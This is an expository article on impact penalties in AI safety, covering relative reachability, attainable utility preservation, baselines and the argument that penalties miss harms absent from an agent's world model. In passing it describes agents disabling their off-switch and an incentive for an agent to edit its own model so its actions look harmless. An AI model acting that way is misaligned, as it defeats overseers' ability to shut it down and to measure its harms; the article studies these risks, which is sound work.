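# Impact penalties and harms that an AI agent's world model leaves out

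## How an impact penalty is computed from an agent's world model

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much its action changes the world compared with some baseline, usually what would happen if the agent did nothing. Designers use it to discourage side effects, which are changes the agent causes in the real world that its task did not call for. AI safety researchers gave the idea its present form in a handful of papers in the second half of the 2010s, and later work mostly reuses their formulas. In each formula, the agent computes the penalty from its world model, which is its internal description of possible states of the world and how actions change them. Damage to something the model leaves out may therefore add nothing to the penalty.

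*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the stock example, in which a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards only the arrival of the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going round takes longer and breaking the vase doesn't lower the reward. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such harm. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the others, so the agent may do serious damage for a tiny gain on its task. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be bad on average, since people have usually arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them. These considerations led to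 the idea of penalising change in general.

Software agents now do much the same thing. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on email, calendar and ticketing tasks. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also made a change nobody had authorised, or 4.1% when ambiguous requests were excluded. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a paper on training such agents, still counts the early penalties on making states unreachable among its forerunners.

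### States, rewards and values

The early papers mostly describe the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. A state $s$ is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. An action $a$ is something the agent can do in that state, and the action $\varnothing$ is doing nothing. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action.

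The reward $R(s,a)$ is the number the agent receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. Small differences in $\gamma$ greatly change the weight of distant rewards. A reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.00003 when $\gamma = 0.9$, and by about two thirds when $\gamma = 0.996$.

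The Q-value $Q_R(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent would collect on average if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on acted as well as possible for the reward $R$. The value $V_R(s)$ is the Q-value of the best action available in $s$. Both describe what the agent could achieve, whether or not it ever tries. For example, if $R$ rewards holding an unbroken vase, its Q-value falls to zero when the only vase breaks, even if the agent's task has nothing to do with vases.

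The designer of a gridworld, a simulated world of a few dozen squares, can give the agent the true transition function, but nobody can do that for a kitchen or an office. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, point out that no agent will ever have the true transition function of the universe, so its own imperfect model has to produce both the baseline and the deviation from it. The model predicts what follows if the agent acts and what follows in the baseline, and it supplies at least some of the features or states that the agent uses to compare the two.

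### Reward minus λ times penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the objective as the agent's ordinary goal minus a multiple of its impact. In the notation above, the agent maximises

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \text{Penalty}(s,a).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much progress on the task offsets a given amount of disturbance to the world. Some papers call it $\mu$ and others $\beta$.

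*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a vase and an omelette to explain why an adjustable penalty is better than a flat ban on irreversible effects. Breaking a vase and breaking eggs are both irreversible, but the robot can reach the far side of the room without breaking the vase if it takes a little longer, while it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. To see how the penalty weight $\lambda$ separates the two cases, take some invented numbers. Suppose the robot loses 2 points for the time it takes to go round the vase, an omelette earns 50 points, and each kind of breakage scores 0.5 on the impact measure. At $\lambda = 1$, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.5 points, which is less than the 2 points lost by going round, so the robot breaks it. At $\lambda = 10$, the penalty for either breakage is 5 points,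 so the robot goes round the vase and still makes the omelette. At $\lambda = 200$, the penalty for breaking eggs is 100 points, which is more than the omelette earns, so the robot doesn't make one. With any $\lambda$ between 4 and 100, the robot does what people want, which is to make the omelette and leave the vase intact.

The formula does not determine where that range lies. Krakovna and colleagues found it by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 for every penalty in every test world, then keeping the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designers wanted. This works in a gridworld, where such a score exists. For a powerful system, Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a very high $\lambda$, at which the agent does nothing, and lowering it until the agent does something useful. They did not trust this method, because a million small reductions might change nothing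 and the next one might take the agent straight past useful behaviour into dangerous behaviour. They also bounded the task reward, so that an enormous gain on the task could not outweigh the penalty for an enormous impact. Naiff and Goel add that the people adjusting $\lambda$ may not notice when they have left the safe range, if the harm is long-term and they cannot foresee it. Because $\lambda$ only multiplies the penalty, changing it has no effect where the agent computes a penalty of zero.

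### What the agent's action is compared with

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the state of the world when the agent was switched on. It requires only a record of that state, not a forecast of the world without the agent. However, the world changes even if the agent does nothing. Amodei and colleagues noted that an agent penalised for distance from the starting state would resist every source of change, including nature and other people. Krakovna and colleagues, who call this behaviour interference, built a small test of it with a sushi restaurant, in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Under some penalties with this baseline, the agent takes the dish off the belt because the customer eating it would be an irreversible departure from the starting state.

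The inaction baseline replaces the starting state with the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein used a version in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. To give that event a probability, they imagined the start signal running through a wire in an unstable gas, with a tiny chance that the gas blocks it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna credited them with introducing the comparison with inaction. The inaction baseline removes interference, since the customer also eats the sushi if the agent never acts. But it makes prediction difficult, because the agent has to simulate a whole history that did not happen.

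The inaction baseline also introduces a fault called offsetting. For example, an agent might be rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end, where it would fall and break. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent's best plan is to lift the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

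*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoided this with the stepwise inaction baseline. At each step, the agent compares acting with doing nothing for that step only, starting from its current state. The penalty counts each change once, when the agent makes it, so the agent has no reason to undo a rescue afterwards.

The one-step comparison can understate delayed effects. If the agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the new baseline. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an off-switch will shut the agent down unless the agent disables it within two steps. The penalty uses a single goal, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch now is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at $\gamma = 0.996$. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the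 agent could still disable the switch a step later. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, although the action's full effect is worth 250.

The remedy is an inaction rollout. Starting from the state after its action, the agent predicts what would happen if it then did nothing for several steps. It makes the same prediction from the state after doing nothing, then compares the later states of the two branches. By then, the agent is still running in one branch and off in the other. Every step of both branches comes from the world model, so the remedy makes the penalty depend more heavily on that model.

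Even with rollouts, the penalty depends on what counts as doing nothing. On a winding road, a driver who lets go of the wheel at any moment will crash. Krakovna and colleagues observe that an agent driving there would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash in the baseline would spill it too. Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that inaction is usually well defined in toy environments and much less so in the real world.

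### Distance over a list of features

The agent then needs to measure how far its action moves the world from the baseline. Counting every difference would not work, because any action rearranges atoms and the rearrangement spreads. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a very long list of features under the heading "twenty billion questions". Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds that match on every feature in the list count as the same world. This is called coarse-graining, which means using one summary description for many distinct situations.

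Write $V_w$ for the list of values that world $w$ gives to the features, $X$ for the event that the AI comes on and $\neg X$ for the event that it does not. The penalty is the largest difference that the AI's being on makes to the probability of any one description:

$$\text{Penalty} = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

The features don't have to be things anyone cares about, as the Io example shows. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted millions if not billions of them, varied enough that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some. Designers have to leave out anything tied too closely to the AI's own existence, such as its electricity consumption.

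In this scheme, people choose the features, and the AI uses its own world model to estimate their probabilities with the AI on and with it off. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this reliance on the AI's own estimates in their list of known issues. They also consider the AI's limits helpful, because when it cannot predict a feature, for example because the weather is chaotic, the two probabilities are close together and it receives only a small penalty for accidental effects.

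The formula has an awkward property if one takes it literally. With billions of features the possible descriptions outnumber the particles in the reachable universe. If the AI's forecasts spread over that many descriptions, each has a minute probability, and so the largest difference between two such probabilities is minute too, however much the AI has changed. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of the maximum. Naiff and Goel restate the idea in a form that compares the values of the features directly:

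$$\text{Penalty} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \left|\phi_i(s_t) - \phi_i(s_t^b)\right|\right].$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the $i$-th feature, $s_t$ the state the agent brings about, $s_t^b$ the baseline state and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over what the agent thinks may happen. If the water quality of a well drops from 0.9 to 0.4 and no other feature moves by more than 0.1, the impact is 0.5.

### Relative reachability

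Krakovna and colleagues, then at DeepMind, wanted a measure that did without a list of features written by hand. Relative reachability compares which states the agent could still get to. They first define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$:

$$\text{Reach}(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right].$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps to get from $x$ to $y$ under a plan of action $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor just for this purpose. A state the agent can reach at once scores 1, a distant one less, and an unreachable one 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over the set $\mathcal{S}$ of all states, compared with the baseline state $s_t^b$:

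$$\text{Penalty} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\left\{0,\; \text{Reach}(s_t^b;y) - \text{Reach}(s_t;y)\right\}.$$

The outer maximum means that losses count and gains do not.

In a room with ten squares and one vase, the model has 20 states, ten robot positions with the vase whole and ten with it broken. With no discounting, all 20 are reachable while the vase is whole and only ten after it breaks, so the penalty is 10/20, or 0.5. With two vases there are 40 states, and the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking both. Earlier methods based the penalty only on whether the agent could return to its earlier state. They gave the maximum penalty whether it broke one vase or a hundred, so after breaking the first it had no further reason to be careful.

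This formula uses the agent's world model in three places. The model supplies $\mathcal{S}$, the set of states to average over. It predicts the baseline state $s_t^b$. It also predicts which states can be reached from which others through long chains of transitions. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model for the baseline and let it learn reachability from the moves it had made, starting from the assumption that no state leads to any other. Comparing all pairs of states is impractical in environments much larger than a gridworld, so they suggested using a set of representative states, which a person or an algorithm would have to choose.

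### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, swaps the reachable states for achievable goals. Turner and colleagues give the agent a set of auxiliary rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$, goals it is not asked to pursue and uses only for measurement. The attainable utility of each goal is how well the agent could do at it from here if it tried, which is exactly what a Q-value expresses. The penalty adds up how much an action changes these values compared with doing nothing:

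$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

The absolute value bars make the penalty count gains as well as losses. Counting gains matters when an agent disables its off-switch. The agent keeps its ability to pursue goals that shutdown would have ended, which is a gain compared with the baseline, so a penalty on losses alone would not count it. Relative reachability is close to a special case of this penalty that uses one auxiliary reward for each state and counts only losses.

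Q-values have no natural unit. Multiply every auxiliary reward by ten and the penalty grows tenfold, though nothing in the world is different. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by the total value the agent could attain if it did nothing now:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose two auxiliary goals are worth 8 and 12 if the agent does nothing, and an action would change them to 6 and 13. The absolute changes add up to 3 and the baseline total is 20, so the scaled penalty is 0.15. Dividing by the baseline total makes values of $\lambda$ comparable across worlds. For example, if reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, the agent can attain nothing afterwards, so the fraction equals 1 and finishing is worth $1 - \lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent never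 finishes, whatever the auxiliary rewards are. A drawback is that adding a third goal worth 80 that the action doesn't affect would reduce the scaled penalty from 0.15 to 0.03, even though the changes still add up to 3.

The designers don't need to know the right goals. In the gridworld tests, Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random, and these rewards were often sufficient to prevent the side effect. But each reward is a function of the states and actions in the agent's model, and each Q-value is a forecast of how much reward the agent could collect by acting well for a long time. The model supplies the forecasts for both acting and doing nothing, so it determines both the numerator and the denominator of the penalty. One version of the agent learned its Q-values by trial and error, without a separate transition function. Even then, its table of values was a rudimentary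 world model, because it had one entry for each state and action the agent could tell apart.

A later variant writes this dependence into the formula. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapted AUP to agents that cannot observe the state of the world directly and hold only a belief $b$, a probability for each possible state. He uses $k$ auxiliary measures, each scoring a state between 0 and 1. If $\bar{u}_i(b)$ is the score the agent expects on the $i$-th measure while it holds belief $b$, the penalty is

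$$\text{Penalty} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left| \bar{u}_i(b') - \bar{u}_i(b) \right|,$$

where $b'$ is the agent's belief after it has acted. Doing nothing leaves the world as it is in Nayebi's one-step setting, so the baseline is simply the belief the agent already holds. One of his measures is whether the off-switch works. An agent that gives this a probability of 0.99 before its action and 0.99 after it pays nothing on that count, whatever has happened to the switch.

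## The view that a penalty is blind to whatever the model leaves out

If an agent breaks its off-switch but still gives the switch a 99% chance of working, an impact penalty does not count the damage. On one view, every impact penalty has this defect. The agent calculates the penalty by comparing two predictions from its own model, so the penalty leaves out any difference that the model cannot represent. People who hold this view expect such gaps in any model an agent could have, and one theorem suggests that a capable agent may do worse than overlook them.

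### When the penalty is exactly zero

Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of true states of the world, each including every well, tree and bank balance, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of states the agent's model can describe. A function $\phi$ maps each true state $s$ to one model state $\phi(s)$. Because the world is far more detailed than the model, $\phi$ maps many true states to the same model state.

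*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) uses a map of this kind to describe agents trained in a simulator. In its example, a driving simulator has no emergency vehicles. The agent therefore treats a road with an ambulance on it and the same road without one as a single state, and it drives on confidently when it should pull over for the ambulance. More practice in the simulator cannot correct this, because the agent can't tell apart two situations that require different actions.

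Now write $\tilde T(\cdot \mid m, a)$ for the agent's prediction of the next model state when it takes action $a$ in model state $m$. The argument is that

$$\tilde T(\cdot \mid \phi(s), a) = \tilde T(\cdot \mid \phi(s), \varnothing) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{Penalty}(s,a) = 0.$$

If the agent measures change against doing nothing for one step, and its model predicts the same state whether it acts or not, each of the main penalties is zero. A distance over features compares the predicted state with itself. Relative reachability subtracts each state's reachability from the same number. In AUP, the two Q-values of every auxiliary goal are equal, as long as the goal rewards states and not the action itself. Inaction rollouts don't change the result, because two branches that start from the same predicted state and continue with the same inaction never separate. The true states don't affect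 the result either, so the penalty is zero even if the action poisons a village that doing nothing would have left unharmed.

Stated this way, the argument is close to a tautology, and defenders of impact penalties can accept it. Armstrong and Levinstein coarse-grained the world on purpose. The dispute is about what $\phi$ erases, and whether anything still in the model changes when the erased thing does. Naiff and Goel point out that a feature nobody values can stand in for one that people do value. The disappearance of the moon would count as a high impact even for people who don't care about the moon itself, because of its knock-on effects. The poisoning of a village well might likewise show up in a model as a rise in bottled water sales. Doing damage may also reduce the agent's own options, and defenders of AUP rest much of their case on that. The penalty is exactly zero only if the harm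 changes none of the predictions the agent uses.

### A pump, a pit and a village well

Suppose an agent runs a pumping station and has to get rid of the station's waste. It can dump the waste in a pit, for a reward of 10, or haul it to a treatment plant, for a reward of 7. Groundwater carries whatever goes into the pit to a village's drinking well. The designers use the scaled AUP penalty with two auxiliary goals, keeping the storage tank full and keeping the access road clear. Each goal is worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and neither dumping nor hauling changes either value. The penalty for dumping is therefore 0/20, so the agent compares $10 - \lambda \cdot 0$ with 7 and dumps the waste whatever the value of $\lambda$.

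Here the well is a missing feature. If the designers add it to the model, along with a third auxiliary goal of keeping its water clean, dumping lowers that goal from 10 to 0 and the penalty becomes

$$\frac{|10-10| + |10-10| + |0-10|}{10+10+10} = \frac{10}{30}.$$

Dumping is now worth $10 - \lambda/3$, so hauling wins once $\lambda$ exceeds 9.

The model may also include the well only as part of a coarse-grained feature. If the model holds the average water quality of 1,000 wells in the district, poisoning one of them lowers the goal from 10 to 9.99. The penalty is 0.01/30, and $\lambda$ must exceed 9,000 before the agent hauls. Setting $\lambda$ that high creates other problems. At $\lambda = 9{,}000$, an action that lowered the road goal from 10 to 9.9 would carry a penalty of 30 points, three times what the agent earns by dumping. And if the trucks wear the road enough to lower that goal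 by 0.01, hauling carries the same penalty as dumping. The agent then prefers dumping at every $\lambda$ up to 30,000, and beyond that it does neither. If the model rounds the average to one decimal place, the penalty for dumping is zero again.

A missing causal link has the same effect even when the model describes the well perfectly. Suppose the agent reads a sensor in the well every week, but its model leaves out the underground flow from the pit. It predicts clean water whether it dumps or not, so the penalty is 0/30. Unlike an agent with no well in its model, this one can find out that something has happened. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, however, it finds out too late, because by the time the sensor detects poison, both acting and doing nothing start from a poisoned well. If the damage is permanent, the agent gets no penalty for further dumping even after it learns about the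 flow, since the goal is worth 0 either way. A baseline that runs from the day the agent was switched on would produce a penalty, but only after the poisoning, when the sensor reading differed from the clean water the agent had predicted.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues average over the model's states, is just as sensitive to how finely the model describes the wells. Suppose poisoned wells stay poisoned and there is no discounting. A model that tracks whether each of the 1,000 wells is clean or poisoned has $2^{1000}$ states. Poisoning one well makes half of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. If the model records only the number of poisoned wells, it has 1,001 states. Poisoning one well then makes only one state unreachable, so the same formula gives a penalty of about 0.001 for the same damage.

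Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that the choice of representation could decide whether a spinning fan counts as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. Describing the world by its large physical objects is not neutral either. Naiff and Goel take an example from Armstrong in which an AI calculates that its actions have put the Earth very slightly off balance, and that this will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. Naiff and Goel conclude that the features in an impact measure have to come from what people value.

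### Why people expect gaps in every model

This matters because designers can't complete the model, whether they write it by hand or have a machine learn it, according to *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a survey of the field by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020). The survey cites two old difficulties in AI. Nobody can list every condition on which the result of an action depends (the qualification problem) or every indirect consequence the action may have (the ramification problem). A model that came close might be too large to compute with. Simulators have the same gaps, because designers build them too.

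The gaps are also systematic. According to *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021), designers make sure that the model contains everything relevant to the task but leave out much of the rest. A robot that pushes boxes gets an accurate model of the reward for moving a box, but perhaps nothing about what a box does to a rug. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the omission, because the robot still delivers the box.

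Saisubramanian and colleagues collected cases from deployed machines. An autonomous car that minimises travel time may drive fast through puddles and soak pedestrians, because its model gives no weight to splashing them. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and locked onto it, a problem that surfaced only once people used such machines in Asia. In Boston, seagulls standing in the street stopped autonomous cars. The cars could detect the birds, but their models did not include the fact that edging forward would startle them until developers added it. These cases roughly illustrate a missing feature, a coarse-grained feature and a missing causal link, respectively. They are evidence that incomplete models cause trouble outside the laboratory, but not that impact penalties fail there, since none of the accounts mentions such a penalty.

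The survey also sorts side effects by seven properties:

| Property | Possible values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A car fails to detect a construction worker's hand gestures |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Someone can repaint a marked wall but can't restore a broken vase |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Every road to the destination has puddles |
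| Frequency | Common or rare | A box-pushing robot works in a house full of rugs |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A robot scratches the wall in 20% of its slips |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot may or may not be able to see the scratch |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | A car soaks a pedestrian and still arrives on time |

The blindness argument mainly concerns side effects that the agent can't observe and that don't interfere with its task. A robot has a reason to change its behaviour if its box gets stuck on the rug, but it still collects its full reward if it dirties the rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish observing an effect from recognising it as harmful, since a robot may see the scratch it made without knowing that anyone minds. An impact penalty was meant to solve the problem of recognising harm by counting the scratch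 whether or not anyone has called scratches bad, but it can't count a scratch that the model can't represent.

The survey is slightly inconsistent about AUP. Its chart of existing methods marks AUP as not depending on whether the agent can observe the side effect, and relative reachability as needing observable side effects. But its text describes AUP as assuming that the agent's state representation is sufficient to calculate the deviations, and therefore as not directly applicable where the representation doesn't match the environment. The text is more accurate, as the zero penalty in the two-goal version of the pump example illustrates.

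Human feedback can expose a gap in an agent's model, but no number of approvals can establish that there is none. Ramakrishnan and colleagues define a blind spot as a model state in which the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real states behind it, so one complaint is enough to prove a blind spot. Suppose the pump agent works at 50 stations and only one has a pit connected to a well. If the model lacks the underground flow, it represents all 50 as the same state, and the agent learns almost nothing about the last station from approvals at the other 49. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein add that methods which learn side effects from feedback usually assume the agent already has the features it needs to learn them. Without those features, the pump agent receives one complaint and 49 approvals for the same action in the same state, and no variable in its model explains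 the difference.

Naiff and Goel worry about models that change as well as models that are incomplete. As an agent learns more about the world, its categories may change, and its measure of impact may then no longer match what people mean by impact. They compare this with a person who loses their faith and comes to see private blasphemy, once a very serious act, as having almost no consequence. They also think an agent has an incentive to alter its own model so that its actions look harmless. They consider this incentive stronger than the one to tamper with a reward signal, because a lower penalty also frees the agent to pursue its goals in the real world. The incentive depends on whether the agent anticipates the penalties its altered model will compute. If it does, it has something to gain by deleting the well from its model first, whereas an agent that judges a plan by its present model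 would still foresee the poisoned well. Naiff and Goel report no experiments on either problem and describe the literature as lacking, but they consider low-impact agency promising, at least in the medium term.

### Why an agent may spend what it does not count

So far, the agent only fails to protect the well. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that under certain conditions an optimising agent drives everything its objective omits down to the lowest possible level. In their model, the state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and people's true utility $U(s)$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. A state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is also continuous and rises with every attribute, so raising one attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. The designers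 give the agent a proxy utility that rises with each of $J$ attributes, where $J < L$, and omits the rest. The agent then moves through feasible states towards the highest proxy utility available.

The first theorem is that if this process settles at a state $s^*$, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its floor, lowering it a little would leave the proxy utility unchanged and create slack in the constraint, which the robot could use to raise a mentioned attribute. That would increase the proxy utility, so $s^*$ could not have been the best state the process could reach.

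Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 and the other two at 6, for a utility of 16, and none of the four can fall below 0. As the system raises revenue and engagement and lowers the other two, utility climbs to 20 when all four are at 5, which is the best feasible outcome. The proxy can still increase beyond that point, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1, the other two are at 0 and utility has fallen to about 14.1.

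The theorem covers any attribute missing from the objective, whether or not the world model includes it. If the agent computes both its reward and its penalty from the model, anything missing from the model is also missing from the objective. The agent can then sacrifice something without knowing it, as long as the model includes the gain from doing so. The pump agent pollutes the well because, in its model, dumping earns 3 points more than hauling. If harming an omitted thing brings no gain, the agent has no reason to seek out the harm, though it may still cause it by accident.

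The theorem also does not apply directly to an agent with an impact penalty. It assumes a proxy that always rises with the mentioned attributes, whereas an impact penalty discourages changes to them, in AUP's case in either direction. A large $\lambda$ may therefore limit how much the agent tries to gain. But a penalty can also shift damage to things the model leaves out. Suppose the pump agent has two auxiliary goals and can also release the waste into a river, for a reward of 12. The model includes the river, and releasing the waste lowers one auxiliary goal from 10 to 4, for a penalty of 6/20, or 0.3. Without a penalty, the agent uses the river. At $\lambda = 10$, the river is worth 9 and the pit is still worth 10, so the agent moves the waste to the pit, and from there it reaches the village's well.

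Critics have questioned how much of the real world meets the theorem's assumptions. In the published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer remarked that the theorem depends heavily on its assumptions of strict increase. These guarantee that every attribute competes with every other. A clean well competes with cheap waste disposal, and diversity competes with advertising for space on a screen. But it is much less clear that a pumping station gains anything by lowering the air pressure in Dhaka.

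Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which optimising any such proxy eventually pushes true utility to any chosen level or below, provided that some unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. The condition is that, for every $u$, the states that satisfy $C(s) \le 0$ and have a utility of at least $u$, ignoring the floors, form a closed and bounded set. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth finds this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the floors may be high. In his example, people value happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ equally, the constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, neither can fall below 0, and the proxy is happiness alone. Optimisation ends at $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if people start with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if they start with 2 of each. The condition is too strong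 because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a replacement condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some unmentioned feature is above its floor today and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present. The first theorem then implies that optimisation ends with utility below its starting point. Actual Balance seems the more useful condition because people can argue about it case by case. For the pump, the question is whether any amount of cheap pumping would make up for the loss of the village's water. The result still describes only the long run and does not estimate how soon utility starts to fall.

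In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) wrote that it was still unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid. They then derived their own conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective over outcomes produces a catastrophe. Under those conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and an agent with the right intermediate level of capability produces valuable outcomes. The recommender's rise to 20 before its fall follows a similar pattern.

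A complete list of attributes wouldn't remove the danger either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with everything people care about but trade one thing against another at different rates than people would. In some feasible outcomes, no attribute can rise without another falling. If people value at least one of these outcomes at $\eta$ or less, some such proxy leads an ever more powerful optimiser to an outcome worth no more than $\eta$. For example, a restaurant agent trained to care about both meals served and customer satisfaction may end up sacrificing satisfaction entirely. The result establishes that such proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. It is still relevant to the district average, where the model includes the well at a thousandth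 of its proper weight.

### Holding unmentioned things fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present their results as a justification for avoiding impact, and one of their remedies is a robot that leaves every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. Write $s_{\mathcal{J}}$ for the mentioned attributes and $s_{\mathcal{K}}^{(0)}$ for the starting values of the unmentioned ones. The designers use the proxy

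$$\tilde U(s_{\mathcal{J}}) = U(s_{\mathcal{J}}, s_{\mathcal{K}}^{(0)}).$$

As long as the unmentioned attributes keep their starting values, proxy utility equals true utility, so every gain in one is a gain in the other. The proof consists of substituting those values. The reviewer who questioned the assumptions of strict increase called the proposition more a definition than a theorem.

Mathematically, it requires only that the unmentioned attributes stay constant, for whatever reason, and nobody has to know what they are. Building the proxy may require some knowledge of them, because the proxy is the true utility function with their present values filled in. If utility is a sum of separate terms, those values add only a constant, and the designers can ignore them. But if the worth of the station's output depends on whether the village has clean water, the designers need to consider the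 well when they set the reward, even if they never list it.

Building such a robot is harder, because something has to keep the attributes constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is difficult to make a robot avoid affecting "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes". They cite work by Armstrong and Levinstein, and by Krakovna and colleagues, as first steps, since those penalties limit how much the agent changes the world as a whole. But the penalties cover only the part of the world the model describes. Neth similarly objects that it is difficult or impossible to hold a feature constant if people can't measure it.

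Holding everything constant may also be a bad aim. Another of the NeurIPS reviewers imagined a growing tree whose height is not among the mentioned attributes. A robot that must keep the height constant would have to keep trimming the tree, so the reviewer thought the remedy suited only a static world where only the robot causes change. A robot whose model omits the tree would not trim it, but would also have no reason to avoid felling it if that saved a minute.

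## The view that preserving options protects things the agent does not name

A penalty might still protect a village well that no designer thought of, if poisoning the well also makes the agent lose something its model does include. Alex Turner, first author of *Conservative Agency*, has made the fullest case for this indirect protection. He argues that designers can penalise changes in what the agent is able to achieve instead of listing the objects worth protecting, because impact is not about which objects have changed. He expects such a penalty to cover much of what designers would have forgotten to list.

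### Impact as a change in what agents can achieve

Most earlier proposals, including one of Turner's own, measured how far one state of the world differs from another. Turner argues against this approach in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019). If something scrambled a group of stars that nobody could ever reach, the physical change would be vast, but nobody would have reason to care. Losing your keys, failing an important exam or getting locked in a room changes very little physically but can be a serious setback. In each case, a person can no longer get something they wanted. On Turner's theory, an event's impact on someone is the change in their attainable utility.

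In Turner's theory, objects matter only because of what people want from them. He thinks that once everything a vase allows its owner to do or enjoy has been counted, measuring vases separately adds nothing. Impact also depends on whose goals are at stake. Turner imagines creatures called Pebblehoarders, who care about pebbles as much as people care about suffering, so losing some pebbles is a disaster for them but trivial for us. A meteor hitting the Earth, however, is bad for almost any agent living there. Turner's proposed penalty relies on harms like the meteor because they can be detected using nearly any goal a designer might pick.

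### Independence from any one description

Turner had earlier listed properties that a good impact measure should have. One was that it should give roughly the same answer however the agent describes the world, since the same action with the same real effects ought to have the same impact. He later stopped endorsing the list as a way of grading measures, but the 2019 essay still argues that impact doesn't depend on one particular description. The example with 1,000 wells showed that relative reachability changes with the description.

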